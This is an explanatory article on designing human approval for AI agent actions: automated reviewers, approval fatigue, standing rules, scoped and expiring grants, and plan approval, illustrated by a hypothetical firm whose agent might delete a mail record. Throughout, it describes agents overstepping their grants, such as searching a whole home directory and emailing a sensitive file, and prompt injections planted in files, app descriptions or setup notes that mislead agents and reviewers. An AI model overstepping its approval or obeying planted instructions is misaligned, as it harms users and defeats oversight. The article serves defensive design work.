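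In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and 99.3% of prompt-injection attempts in three categories of attack. It also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This approval rate shows that the reviewer seldom blocks actions users would allow, but it is weak evidence of good judgement because OpenAI counted every user approval as correct. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that people and automated attacks misled the reviewer into approving commands. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, 5.83% of prompt injections succeeded against an OpenAI model with this reviewer, compared with 19.03% when the agent had full access. OpenAI updated the reviewer after that test.

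Codex interrupts the agent after its automated reviewer refuses three requests in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. Requests to operate an app through the screen still go directly to the user. As of May 2026, OpenAI's documentation listed the user as the default approver and the automated reviewer as an option. Google's Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot also ask the user to approve file writes by default.

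Some companies have a person check particular kinds of action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes three customers. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro built a tool in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack. An engineer at the software company Gusto still checks every call himself when the agent works on production infrastructure. A manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, a rule that would cover Larkfield's staff email. Anthropic published these stories to promote auto mode, so it had little reason to exaggerate how much customers still check themselves.

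Researchers have also tried to predict users' answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 people about permission decisions and used the findings to design a prediction model. Wang and colleagues cite 85.1% accuracy for AutoPermissions, a system of this kind. But a model trained on the decisions of people who approve by reflex will reproduce that habit.

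### An attention budget for 200 calls

Suppose an agent makes 200 calls in an afternoon. The table shows how long a person would spend on approvals at 16 and 33 seconds each, two decision times from a study of approval interfaces. The middle rows use rates from the systems above, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| What reaches the person | Requests | At 16 seconds | At 33 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
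| Every call | 200 | 53 min | 1 h 50 min |
| What remains after an 84% cut | 32 | 9 min | 18 min |
| Calls that the first stage of Anthropic's classifier would block (8.5%) | 17 | 5 min | 9 min |
| Calls that leave OpenAI's sandbox (7.2%) | 14 | 4 min | 8 min |
| The ten riskiest calls | 10 | under 3 min | under 6 min |

These times leave out the disruption of being interrupted, which also falls when there are fewer requests. A designer could instead keep the total time the same and have the approver look more closely at fewer calls. The 53 minutes would allow more than five minutes for each of the ten riskiest calls, enough for Larkfield's approver to ask a colleague what the mail record does. The extra time matters because Anthropic's testers did badly even early in a session.

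Picking the ten riskiest calls requires a ranking, and any dangerous call ranked eleventh or lower goes ahead without a person seeing it. If *r* is the share of dangerous calls that the ranking brings to a person, and *b* is the share of those that the person refuses, then

share of dangerous calls stopped by the person = *r* × *b*.

Asking about every call makes *r* equal to 1, but *b* may be very low. At the testers' rate, a person who sees every call stops about 14% of the dangerous ones. If a ranking sends 80% of the dangerous calls to a person who refuses 60% of those, the person stops 48%. Sixty percent is about what Yan's participants achieved with 18 readable requests, though nobody has shown that approvers would do as well on the riskiest calls from real work. If approvers pay no more attention than before, the ranking reduces the share they stop from 14% to about 11%.

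The same formula gives the refusal rate a person would need to match the second stage of Anthropic's classifier. The first stage flagged 93.4% of the real overreach and the full system blocked 83%, so a person who received the flagged calls would have to refuse about 89% of the dangerous ones to do equally well. That person would face about 17 requests in 200 calls, most of them harmless.

### The dispute over replacing the approver

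Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, including the experiment with 1,053 testers. Anthropic compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, and it still advises users to review high-stakes production changes personally.

Wang and colleagues argue that human participation is indispensable "given current capabilities", partly because instructions are imprecise. A request such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify how far the agent may go, and sometimes only the user knows the answer. A more capable model wouldn't help in those cases, because it couldn't find the answer either. They cite a study in which letting agents ask clarifying questions raised task success by up to 74%.

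They also argue that a model guarding another model can be compromised by the same attack. If a user states a limit directly, such as a rule that the agent may read only one folder, no model has to infer it. Finally, they cite industry practice, since all 21 products they surveyed kept people involved.

The appeal to industry practice quickly became outdated, because Anthropic made automated review its default after the survey ended. But people still set the rules and boundaries in both Claude Code and Codex, so Wang and colleagues could fairly say that these products haven't removed human participation. OpenAI's own attack tests partly support their worry about shared weaknesses. Anthropic's design partly addresses this worry by keeping tool results, which are the most likely to carry an attack, away from the classifier.

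Their case for stating limits directly is a stronger case for sandboxes and written rules than for prompts in the middle of a task. Anthropic largely agrees about such limits. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company argues that safety depends on fixed limits on files, networks and execution, and that prompts and the model's own safeguards aren't enough.

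The argument from missing information is harder to answer. Anthropic's analysis of the cases its classifier missed supports it, since the classifier usually misjudged what the user had agreed to, which the user knows and the classifier has to infer. But approvers who click by reflex don't use what they know, and Wang and colleagues themselves describe today's users as "OK-button machines". They propose that software approve low-risk actions and ask people about high-risk ones. RTBAS, a research system that works this way, stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%.

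This proposal is close to what the engineers at Nuro and Gusto built or do by hand. The main disagreement is about ambiguous calls, which auto mode leaves to the classifier and Wang and colleagues would give to a person. At Larkfield, the renewal and the two changed records follow directly from the instruction, so an automated reviewer could reasonably allow them. But the reviewer can't tell from the instruction whether anyone at the company still needs the mail record, and deleting it could cut off incoming mail before anyone notices. Larkfield should send that call to a person, using an "ask" rule for deletions so that the request doesn't depend on the classifier's judgement.

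## Covering several steps with one approval: checkpoints, session grants and standing rules

One approval can cover a list of calls, a stretch of finished work, or calls the agent hasn't made yet. Each of these reduces interruptions but hides something different from the approver.

| Form of approval | What one "yes" covers at Larkfield | What the approver doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | The two record changes and the deletion, in one list, before any of them runs | What the calls do in combination, and whether the later ones still make sense if an earlier one fails |
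| Checkpoint | Everything the agent has done since the last check | Each step before it ran, so any lasting damage has already happened |
| Session grant | Every later `update_record` call until the session ends | The arguments of those calls, such as the record and the new address |
| Standing rule | Every `update_record` call in any task until someone removes the rule | The arguments, and also the tasks, most of which nobody has thought of yet |

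Here, the approver gives one answer for the whole batch, unlike in the batched mode of LangChain's toolkit, where the person decides on each call. Larkfield's approver could still notice the deletion in a batch, because it appears in the list. Someone who gives a session grant or writes a standing rule agrees to calls that don't exist yet, so they can't read them first.

### When to stop a long task for a check

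In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents through tasks such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, they usually read the agent's history from the beginning, found the first wrong step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

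The model that Zhou and colleagues built from this pattern minimises the total time a task takes. After each step, the harness either lets the agent continue or asks the person to check. Every step has its own probability of success, and once one step goes wrong, the model counts everything after it as wrong too. For each possible position of the next check, the model adds up three amounts:

- the time the person needs to look at the current result;
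- the expected time for the rest of the task, weighted by the probability that the result is right;
- the expected time to find the first wrong step, redo the work from there and finish the task, weighted by the probability of each place where the error could be.

A program works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and stores the best place for the next check from every starting point. Steps that are more likely to fail get more checks. In a simulated 16-step task, the checks clustered around four steps with a success rate of 75%.

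Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 and played a cooking game in 16. Each person did every task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The agent made its mistake at the same point both times.

Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for the game. It came mostly from tasks with early errors, which people finished about 29% faster. Tasks with errors in the middle were about 2% faster, and those with late errors were 4.5% slower because of the additional checks. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks. Each check took 38% less time on average, since people had fewer new steps to think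 about.

Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with a single check at the end, so the result doesn't show how much time the schedule saves over approving every step. They also simulated checks at random points, and their schedule was slightly faster than the best random one in each task, but the simulation used the same assumptions as the model. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. The schedule would save people less time with an agent that makes fewer mistakes, because an extra check in an error-free run only adds a delay.

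The model also assumes that a person who checks always recognises an error. In the study with eight people, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, although they had been asked to judge whether the work was correct. The main experiment measured how quickly people completed the tasks, not how much harm their checks would prevent.

### A simplified formula for the interval

A calculation much simpler than the model by Zhou and colleagues illustrates why the best interval between checks is longer than one step but shorter than the whole task. Suppose a check takes *c* seconds, a step takes *t* seconds, each step goes wrong with probability *p*, and the agent runs *n* steps between checks.

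Checking then costs *c*/*n* seconds per step. An error falls about halfway through the interval on average, so the agent has to redo roughly *n*/2 steps, which takes *tn*/2 seconds. Since a step goes wrong with probability *p*, the expected cost of redoing work is *ptn*/2 per step. Together,

time lost per step = *c*/*n* + *ptn*/2.

A longer interval reduces the cost of checking and increases the cost of redoing work. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

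*n* = √(2*c*/(*pt*)).

If a check takes 20 seconds, a step takes 10 seconds and 5% of steps go wrong, the best interval between checks is √80, or about 9 steps. The task then loses about 4.5 seconds per step, compared with about 20 if the person checks every step and 8 if they check every 30. Intervals of 5 or 15 steps lose only slightly more time than 9, so a designer doesn't need precise inputs. If only 1% of steps go wrong, the best interval is 20 steps.

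Computer engineers have used a formula of this form for fifty years to decide how often a long computation should save its state. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation of the version J. W. Young published in 1974. In Young's formula, the best time between saves is √(2*T*<sub>f</sub>*T*<sub>s</sub>), where *T*<sub>f</sub> is the average time between failures and *T*<sub>s</sub> is the time a save takes. Replacing *T*<sub>f</sub> with *t*/*p* and *T*<sub>s</sub> with *c* gives the result above.

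The simplified formula leaves out the time people spend finding the error. It also assumes that every check catches one. If a check catches an existing error with probability *d*, the error survives an average of (1 − *d*)/*d* further intervals, and the formula becomes

*n* = √(*c*/(*pt*(1/*d* − 1/2))).

With the same inputs and a person who catches half the errors, the best interval falls from 9 steps to about 5. This holds only if people stay equally careful when they check more often, and the studies of repeated prompts suggest they may not. Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping more than one saved state, because the latest one may already contain a missed error. An agent's harness should do the same, so that a person who discovers a mistake late can return to a state saved before the last check.

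### Irreversible steps

With a nine-step interval, the first check at Larkfield would come after call 9. By then the agent would have paid for the renewal, changed both records and deleted the mail record. The formula treats a wrong deletion as ten seconds of work to redo, but the company might lose messages it can't recover.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some errors do much more harm than wasting time, such as sending an email to the wrong person, permanently deleting a file or breaching someone's privacy. They leave mandatory checks before high-stakes actions to future work. Until someone extends the model, a designer needs a separate rule that makes the harness ask before these calls run, wherever they fall in the interval.

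A rough calculation can help decide which calls deserve such a rule. A check beforehand is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the call is wrong, *d* is the chance that the approver notices, *L* is the loss from a wrong call, and *c* is the effort of checking, measured in the same units as *L*. Suppose that Larkfield's staff would lose an hour, or 3,600 seconds, if the mail record were wrongly deleted. With a 1% chance that the deletion is wrong and a 60% chance that the approver notices, the check saves an expected 21.6 seconds, slightly more than the 20 seconds it takes. The case for checking would be much stronger if the deletion lost a customer's order.

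The approver can use the same pause to review the reversible work done since the last check. A request to delete the mail record could also show the two changed records, so Larkfield would not need another interruption to review them.

### What happened when people wrote their own rules

Standing rules could in principle avoid many of these pauses, because the user decides once and the harness applies the decision every time. Yan's study, the source of the 59.6% figure for per-call approval, also tested standing rules. All 113 participants supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which were overreach.

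The first group approved every action. In the second group, a model reviewed the actions and sent some to the participant. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without a request.

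| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. The 53.9% in the second group also reflects human decisions, because the model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants. That group's results therefore don't show how often an automated reviewer would miss overreach.

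The rules gave little protection because most of them didn't decide anything in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 went back to the participants, who approved 133 by hand, accounting for most of the 148 that ran.

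Selection could explain some of the high approval rate. Participants who firmly opposed an action could block it with a "never" rule, which left more permissive people to answer the requests. But selection can't explain the whole difference between the groups, because the 39.6% already includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan says the study can't show why people with their own rules approved more.

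People probably chose "ask" so often because a single rule had to cover different kinds of actions. The spending rule applied to both a $35 ride to the airport, which the task required, and a $25 lounge pass, which it didn't, so a firm rule would have been wrong about one of them. People had also answered questions about two examples from each category beforehand, and when their two answers differed, they usually chose "ask" (53 of 66 cases).

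Broad categories are only part of the explanation. Every private-information action that day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the task, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance which actions the rule would cover. Participants also didn't always act on their earlier preferences. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to a similar example but set the rule to "ask". They later approved the action in 24 of those cases.

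The difference between writing rules and approving every action was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and it remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The 14.5-point difference between writing rules and automated review did not. After randomly assigning the initial participants, Yan recruited more people for the own-rules group alone, increasing it from 16 to 35. In the original sample, that group blocked 25 points less overreach than the people who approved every action, so the later recruits don't seem to have caused the result. But the smaller sample gives a less precise estimate, and a simulated day with no money or data at stake may not predict what people would do with their own accounts.

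Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a designer can't tell from users' sense of control whether a permission system protects them. Larkfield's "ask" rule for deletions ensures that a person gets the request, but as this study showed, a person can still approve a request by mistake.

### How "always allow" grows too broad

An "allow" rule has the opposite problem, because it permits far more than the user intended. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe a user who asks an agent to answer a customer's product question. The agent wants to search the sales folder for a price, and the user, tired of prompts, chooses "Always allow" for the search tool. Later the agent uses the same tool to search the whole home directory, finds a sensitive file, and sends it with an email tool that the user has also approved. The harness compares only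 the tools' names, so neither call triggers an approval request.

Limiting the rule to one project doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues point out that this limit controls when the rule applies, not what the tool can reach. While the agent works in the sales project, it can still search every other folder without asking.

Rules for shell commands can become equally broad. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written such a rule, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. If someone allows Python so that a script can count the lines in a file, the same rule also allows a script that deletes the file.

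The article doesn't make clear what the 5% and 43% are shares of. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who has written a rule has one that allows almost anything, but if they are shares of people with rules, about half of those people do. Auto mode suspends these broad rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

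Users start Claude Code in bypass mode, which turns off permission checks, in a quarter of interactive sessions. This amounts to a session grant for every action. The 62% figure for bypass mode and "don't ask again" combined is harder to interpret, because "don't ask again" may cover only a single command.

### Limiting what a grant covers

Li and colleagues built a system called ConLeash that attaches limits to the user's approval. It describes each call by four properties: where its data come from, where they go, how sensitive they are, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. A stored approval covers a new call only if it stays within the approved limits on all four. In the sales example, the user could allow searches in one file or in its folder. A search of the home directory would exceed either limit and trigger a new approval request.

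Users can also write prohibitions that override every grant, such as a ban on sending files from outside the project to external recipients. The software tracks sensitive data from one call to the next, so an agent can't get around the prohibition by compressing a file before emailing it.

On a benchmark built by Li and colleagues, who also built ConLeash, the system let 98.3% of harmless calls run without an approval request and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded the user's approval. In 50 real agent sessions, it detected 278 of 291 calls that crossed an approved limit. Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary tool-wide prompts. They gave lasting permission 3.5 times as often when the options had limits, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. This suggests that people will make decisions in advance if the choice is narrow and they are looking at a specific call. Yan's participants, by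 contrast, had to write broad rules before seeing any calls. But the sample was small, and more lasting permissions are an improvement only if users choose suitable limits.

For Larkfield, a suitable grant would let the agent change the main record and the `www` record to the new server's address, with a limit of two changes in total. The grant would not cover deleting the mail record or pointing it at the new server. A spending limit set in advance works the same way for payments.

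A rule about consequences, such as "never delete", also depends on software that recognises which tools can delete. Yan built a classifier for this, though the experiment with 113 people didn't use it. In simulations of "never" rules, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in the blocked category. It relied on each tool's description and didn't inspect the arguments of individual calls. For a small set of tools, a developer can avoid these errors by assigning the categories by hand.

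Yan suggests showing people examples of what a rule would cover before they choose it. For instance, after a user approves several messages to the same recipient, the harness could propose a rule for that recipient alone and keep asking about new recipients. The user should still have to confirm the rule, because repeated approvals can come from fatigue rather than preference. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, which would suit a calendar entry but not Larkfield's deletion.

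### When a grant should end

A narrow grant can still last too long. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes three ways an agent can hold more permission than it needs: the permissions cover too much, the agent gets them too early, or it keeps them after use. Its comparison includes a system that grants each permission only when a step first needs it but never withdraws it automatically. This avoids early grants, but by the end of the task the agent holds every permission it has used.

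Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, tested PORTICO, a system that keeps coding agents from holding on to access after they need it. PORTICO gives the agent temporary access to a resource for one part of a task. When trusted software detects that this part is finished, PORTICO withdraws the access and rejects any attempt to reuse it. It rejected all ten attempts at later reuse in the tests, while an otherwise similar system that never withdrew access allowed all ten. Both systems completed the tasks equally well. The comparison system could not stop reuse, so the result shows that withdrawal works with little effect on task completion, but not how often agents misuse leftover access.

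A time limit is simpler to build, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that it solves only part of the problem. A one-hour grant for Larkfield's DNS records might remain valid for 55 minutes after the agent has finished with them. It might also expire mid-task and force a new request that no longer includes the reason the agent needs access. Alternatives include ending the grant after a set number of uses or when the task is done. Larkfield could end its grant after two record changes and keep the time limit in case the agent never makes the second one. The paper also warns against asking for renewal too often, because tired users choose a broad "remember my approval" option.

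A change of plan is another reason to ask again. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends keeping the user's boundaries in place when the agent changes its approach. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving the agent limited access to explore first, then requiring a separate request for any further access. Larkfield's agent could list the DNS records under the initial grant and use what it found to request the two changes. If it then decided that the mail record was a leftover, it would need a new request to delete it.

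### Reviewing and withdrawing grants

Users can't correct an overly broad grant if they can't find it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which covers agents acting within a person's online accounts, recommends telling users what data a grant exposes, how long it lasts, what it permits and which actions still need separate confirmation. It also recommends logs that link each action to its authorisation. With such a log, Larkfield could trace an unexpected record change to a grant from an earlier task.

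Many proposed systems give users little control after the initial decision. Of the 21 that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Two other systems turn users' answers into lasting policy without giving users a way to undo it.

Even when users can see a list of grants, removing one may not end the agent's access. *AC4A* (2026), which describes a permission system with a dashboard, notes that two grants can cover the same resource and leaves users to manage the overlap. If Larkfield removed a grant for the `www` record but kept one for all DNS records, the agent could still change `www`. The dashboard should therefore show what the agent can still do after a removal.

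According to *Delegation Rights*, withdrawal should also cancel active credentials and stop pending actions. But some requests will already have left the harness. If Larkfield withdraws the payment grant while the registrar is processing the renewal, the harness can block a second attempt. The outcome of the original request remains unknown, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out. The harness should check with the registrar and tell the user whether the payment went through.

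## Asking for approval of a plan

Approving a plan, like a session grant, covers calls that the agent hasn't made yet. But all of those calls belong to one task, so the approver can compare them with the original instruction. A plan can therefore reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task before it acts on the mistake. Such misunderstandings were the most common reason for stepping in among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed. Some harnesses leave it to the model to follow the plan, which weakens the control that approval gives.

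### Prose plans and enforced plans

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that uses prose plans. When the user enters a task, a model called the Orchestrator lists the steps and names the agent that will carry out each one. The user can edit the steps, request changes in a message or press "Accept Plan". The Orchestrator then instructs the other agents and determines when each step is complete. The published algorithm does not check the agents' clicks and commands against the plan.

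One accepted step can cover many actions. On WebVoyager, a set of web-browsing tasks, the prototype's median plan had two steps, and a successful run took a median of 114 seconds. The agent typically acted about every five seconds, so a single step covered roughly ten actions.

In an enforced plan, the harness permits only the operations on an approved list. The model can propose other calls, but the harness doesn't run them. At Larkfield, the difference would look like this:

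| | Prose plan | Enforced plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the approver accepts | "Update the DNS records for the new server" | `update_record` for larkfield.example and for `www`, once each |
| What decides whether a call fits | The model's reading of the sentence | The harness's comparison of the call with the list |
| What happens to the mail record | The agent deletes it if the model counts this as updating | The harness stops the deletion |

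Mozannar and colleagues chose prose for plans because users can easily read and edit it. They note that a Python program would be more flexible but harder to understand.

### How ACE fixes the steps in advance

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, present an enforced design for assistants that use apps from outside developers. One of their examples is a request to load a document called `file.txt` and summarise it. ACE handles the request in five steps:

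1. A planning model receives the user's request and nothing else. It doesn't see the document or the list of installed apps. It invents the apps it would need, here `DocumentLoader` and `TextSummarizer`, and defines what goes into and comes out of each.
2. The model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. This program loads the document, passes the text to the summariser and displays the result. The language allows conditions and simple loops, but limits them so that other software can analyse the program before it runs.
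3. The system matches each invented app with an installed one. It makes a shortlist by comparing descriptions, and a model then judges whether each candidate can do the job. The model judges every candidate separately, so a malicious app can't use its own description to push a rival out of the plan.
4. Where several apps would work, the system prefers those that need the fewest privileges. It also traces where the data would go and rejects any version that would send private data to an app without clearance.
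5. The harness runs the program. Each app runs in isolation and receives only the data it needs.

The steps are fixed before any app returns text that an attacker could have written. An instruction hidden in `file.txt` might distort the summary, but it couldn't add a step that emails the document to somebody. In its designers' own experiments, ACE stopped every attack in InjecAgent, a standard set of prompt-injection tests.

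Enforcing a plan's steps doesn't make the values in them correct. If an attacker changed the server address on the hosting company's page, the agent would follow the plan and still pass the false address to `update_record`, sending Larkfield's visitors to the wrong server. The approver can check the address only after the agent has looked it up.

ACE's protection comes from software. A designer who also wants human approval could add it between steps 4 and 5, when the program names the real apps but none of them has run. The approver would be reviewing a program, so the harness would need to turn each line into a plain sentence.

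### Why users reject so many plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but a plan also contains more choices to object to, which could produce the same gap even if users were equally careful with both.

Suppose that users object to each choice 3% of the time, that their objections are independent, and that they reject a plan if they object to any part of it. For a plan with *k* choices,

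rejection rate = 1 − 0.97<sup>*k*</sup>.

With 16 choices, the rate is 39%, so the gap alone doesn't show that users are more careful with plans. They may be equally careful with both, but this calculation can't confirm that because nobody has published how many choices a typical Claude Code plan contains.

Anthropic also doesn't report why users rejected plans. Larkfield's manager might reject a plan because she would rather renew for two years, or because she forgot to mention that the staff should hear about the move beforehand. Either rejection would improve the result without preventing any harm. In a 12-person study of Magentic-UI, seven participants edited plans before execution, usually to add preferences like these.

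Measuring the unsafe approval rate for plans would require an experiment that puts a known dangerous step into some plans. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers tested only single commands.

### How well people recognise a flawed plan

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) provide the closest available evidence in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They recruited 347 people online to work with a simulated assistant on six everyday tasks, including a credit card payment, a repair appointment and a flight booking. They analysed results from 248, excluding those who failed attention checks and four who produced unusually many poor plans. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, while others had to accept it as written. In each group, some could correct individual actions during execution. Three of the tasks came with a sound plan and three with a flawed one.

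For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. This measures something close to approval, but a "no" didn't stop the assistant.

The 127 people who couldn't edit the plans all judged the same six. On average across the published results for each task, about 87% of them trusted the flawed plans and about 87% trusted the sound ones, so their answers were almost no help in identifying the flawed plans. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that the flawed plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required.

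However, trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake. The researchers graded the plans by their own criteria, and the assistant sometimes succeeded despite the flaw. Without human involvement, it completed the credit card task correctly 78% of the time.

The currency task is a clearer failure. Participants wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the assistant could carry out only one operation per step, so it always missed one of them. The tutorial had explained this limit, but 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit the plan still trusted it.

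Giving people editing tools helped only a little. About one in eight of those who could edit the currency plan ended up with a correct result. Editing also made the three sound plans worse. They started with the top score of 5, and their averages after editing ranged from 4.3 to 4.8. In the alarm-setting task, success fell from about 92% to about 79%. Participants had a small financial incentive to get both the plan and the result right, so indifference is an unlikely explanation.

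Even with a top-scoring plan, 235 of 717 runs failed. In almost all of these, the model filled in a wrong value or couldn't produce a valid operation. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, and current models would make far fewer such mistakes. But when someone approves a prose plan, a model still has to turn each approved sentence into a call that the approver hasn't seen.

Better models also write fewer flawed plans. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, asked three models for 200 plans each. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 with faulty content and 16 that the software couldn't read, while GPT-5-mini produced 5 faulty plans in total. Having fewer flawed plans doesn't make the remaining faults easier to notice. Anthropic's testers did badly when a single dangerous command appeared among routine ones, and people approving plans may have the same difficulty when nearly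 every plan is sound.

### Planning together with the agent

By revising a plan, a user can supply knowledge that the agent lacks. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a request to buy a laptop charger. The agent plans to search Amazon, but the user knows that only the manufacturer sells the official charger and changes the step. Correcting the plan takes a few seconds, whereas the agent might otherwise spend several minutes finding the wrong product.

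In a study of Magentic-UI, 12 participants each used the agent for an hour. They had it order a pizza, collect recipes and compare ticket prices, all at the same time. Many liked planning with the agent, but five found the plans wordy, with several ideas packed into one step. Ten changed something about the plan during execution, with mixed success. One complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". So even when the interface accepts an edit to the plan, the agent may not follow it.

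A study by He, Kim and colleagues tested whether better editing tools lead to better plans. Their prototype displays a plan as a diagram, with a box for each subtask and arrows for the data passed between subtasks. Thirteen people from one research laboratory were given plans that could contain errors, and had to revise them and answer eight questions. For half of the questions, they could only comment on the whole plan or edit the boxes by hand. For the other half, they could also comment on a selected part or have a model split and merge boxes.

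The additional tools made editing feel easier but didn't improve the results. Participants answered 33 of 52 questions correctly with them and 37 of 52 without. This difference could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to expect that richer tools will help people find errors.

Ten of the 13 participants preferred to inspect the plan before running it, and the other three ran it early to see what would fail. Participants generally said they check a model's output, but they checked less in the second half of a session and began to accept results that merely looked plausible. He, Kim and colleagues attribute this to fatigue. Asking for approval of a plan reduces the number of requests, but each one takes more effort to read, so a designer can't assume that approval fatigue will disappear.

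Revising a plan can also introduce changes that nobody requested. When a user comments on the whole plan, the model rewrites all of it, which one participant compared to "rolling a dice". In a separate test on 1,150 deliberately broken plans, rewriting the whole plan preserved 97% to 100% of the steps that should have stayed the same, depending on the type of correction. Rewriting only the selected part preserved almost all the other steps, but the new part often fitted the rest of the plan less well. The researchers recommend showing users what a revision would change before applying it. Otherwise, someone who has approved one version must read all of the next to find a step that changed by accident.

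### Larkfield's plan to "update records"

Suppose Larkfield's agent submits this plan before looking at anything: "Renew the domain for one year. Update the DNS records for the new server. Tell the staff." The manager approves the plan because it matches her instruction. The agent then lists the records, finds three that point to the old server, and concludes that it must delete the mail record.

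When a plan is written in prose, a model decides whether the deletion is still part of "update". Magentic-UI returns to the user with a new plan when its Orchestrator judges that the old one no longer works. If the Orchestrator treated the deletion as a normal part of updating, the user would not be shown a new plan.

Magentic-UI has another safeguard that doesn't depend on the plan. The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The harness asks the user to approve every action in the "always" group, and a separate model decides which of the "maybe" actions need approval. If Larkfield's developer put `delete_record` in the "always" group, the manager would receive a request for each deletion even though she had accepted the plan.

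An enforced plan that allowed only the two intended changes would also stop the deletion. But enforcement does not stop a harmful change that the plan permits. If the plan let the agent change every record pointing to the old server, the agent would give the mail record the new server's address. Incoming mail would stop, but the harness would detect no departure from the plan.

The agent can't always name the right records before it has read them, so one solution is to approve the work in two stages. The first plan allows only lookups, and the agent then submits a second plan that names each record it wants to change. The second plan is much easier to judge, but this approach gives up part of ACE's protection. By then the agent may have read the hosting company's setup notes, and an instruction planted in them could have added the deletion to the plan. The harness could reduce this risk by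 passing the planning model only the server's address and Larkfield's own list of records.

### When a departure needs fresh approval

If an agent had to ask again after every small deviation from the plan, plan approval would turn back into approval of every call. The studies of joint planning didn't test when an agent should ask again, so the rules are a matter of judgement. A reasonable one is to ask when a deviation would change an outside effect, or when a fact the approver relied on is no longer true.

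| Departure | Example at Larkfield | Fresh approval? |
|---|---|---|
| A retry, or another way to look up the same fact | The agent finds the server's address on a different page of the hosting account | No |
| A new operation with an outside effect | It wants to delete the mail record | Yes |
| An approved operation on a new target | It wants to change the mail record's address | Yes |
| A value beyond the approved limit | The renewal costs $90 instead of $24 | Yes |
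| A missing or failed safety check | The new server doesn't answer, but the agent wants to change the records anyway | Yes |
| A step that is no longer needed | A colleague has already told the staff, so the agent doesn't send the email | No, but the final report should mention it |

The harness should detect these departures itself wherever it can, because a model that has misread the plan is unreliable at detecting when it has departed from it. If the plan is enforced, the harness only needs to compare each call with the list. For a prose plan, the designer needs fixed rules for risky operations, such as Magentic-UI's labels or Larkfield's "ask" rule for deletions.

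The new request should show what has changed and what the agent has already done. Larkfield's manager needs to know that the agent has paid for the renewal and changed two records, and that it is now asking to delete a third record that was not in the plan. If she refuses, the rest of the plan should remain approved so that the staff still get their email. She may want to give a different instruction instead. Four of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study asked for a third option besides approving and rejecting an action.

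Asking again can also be pointless. Three participants found it excessive to request a change to the plan and then have to approve the revised plan. The harness could skip the second approval if the requested change is the only difference between the two versions. It would have to compare them to check, because a model sometimes changes other steps when it rewrites a plan.

### How much detail a plan needs

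A plan is detailed enough if the approver could use it to decide whether a later call is covered. "Update the DNS records" is not detailed enough, because two careful readers could disagree about whether it covers deleting a record. Words such as "tidy up", "fix" and "handle" usually cause the same problem.

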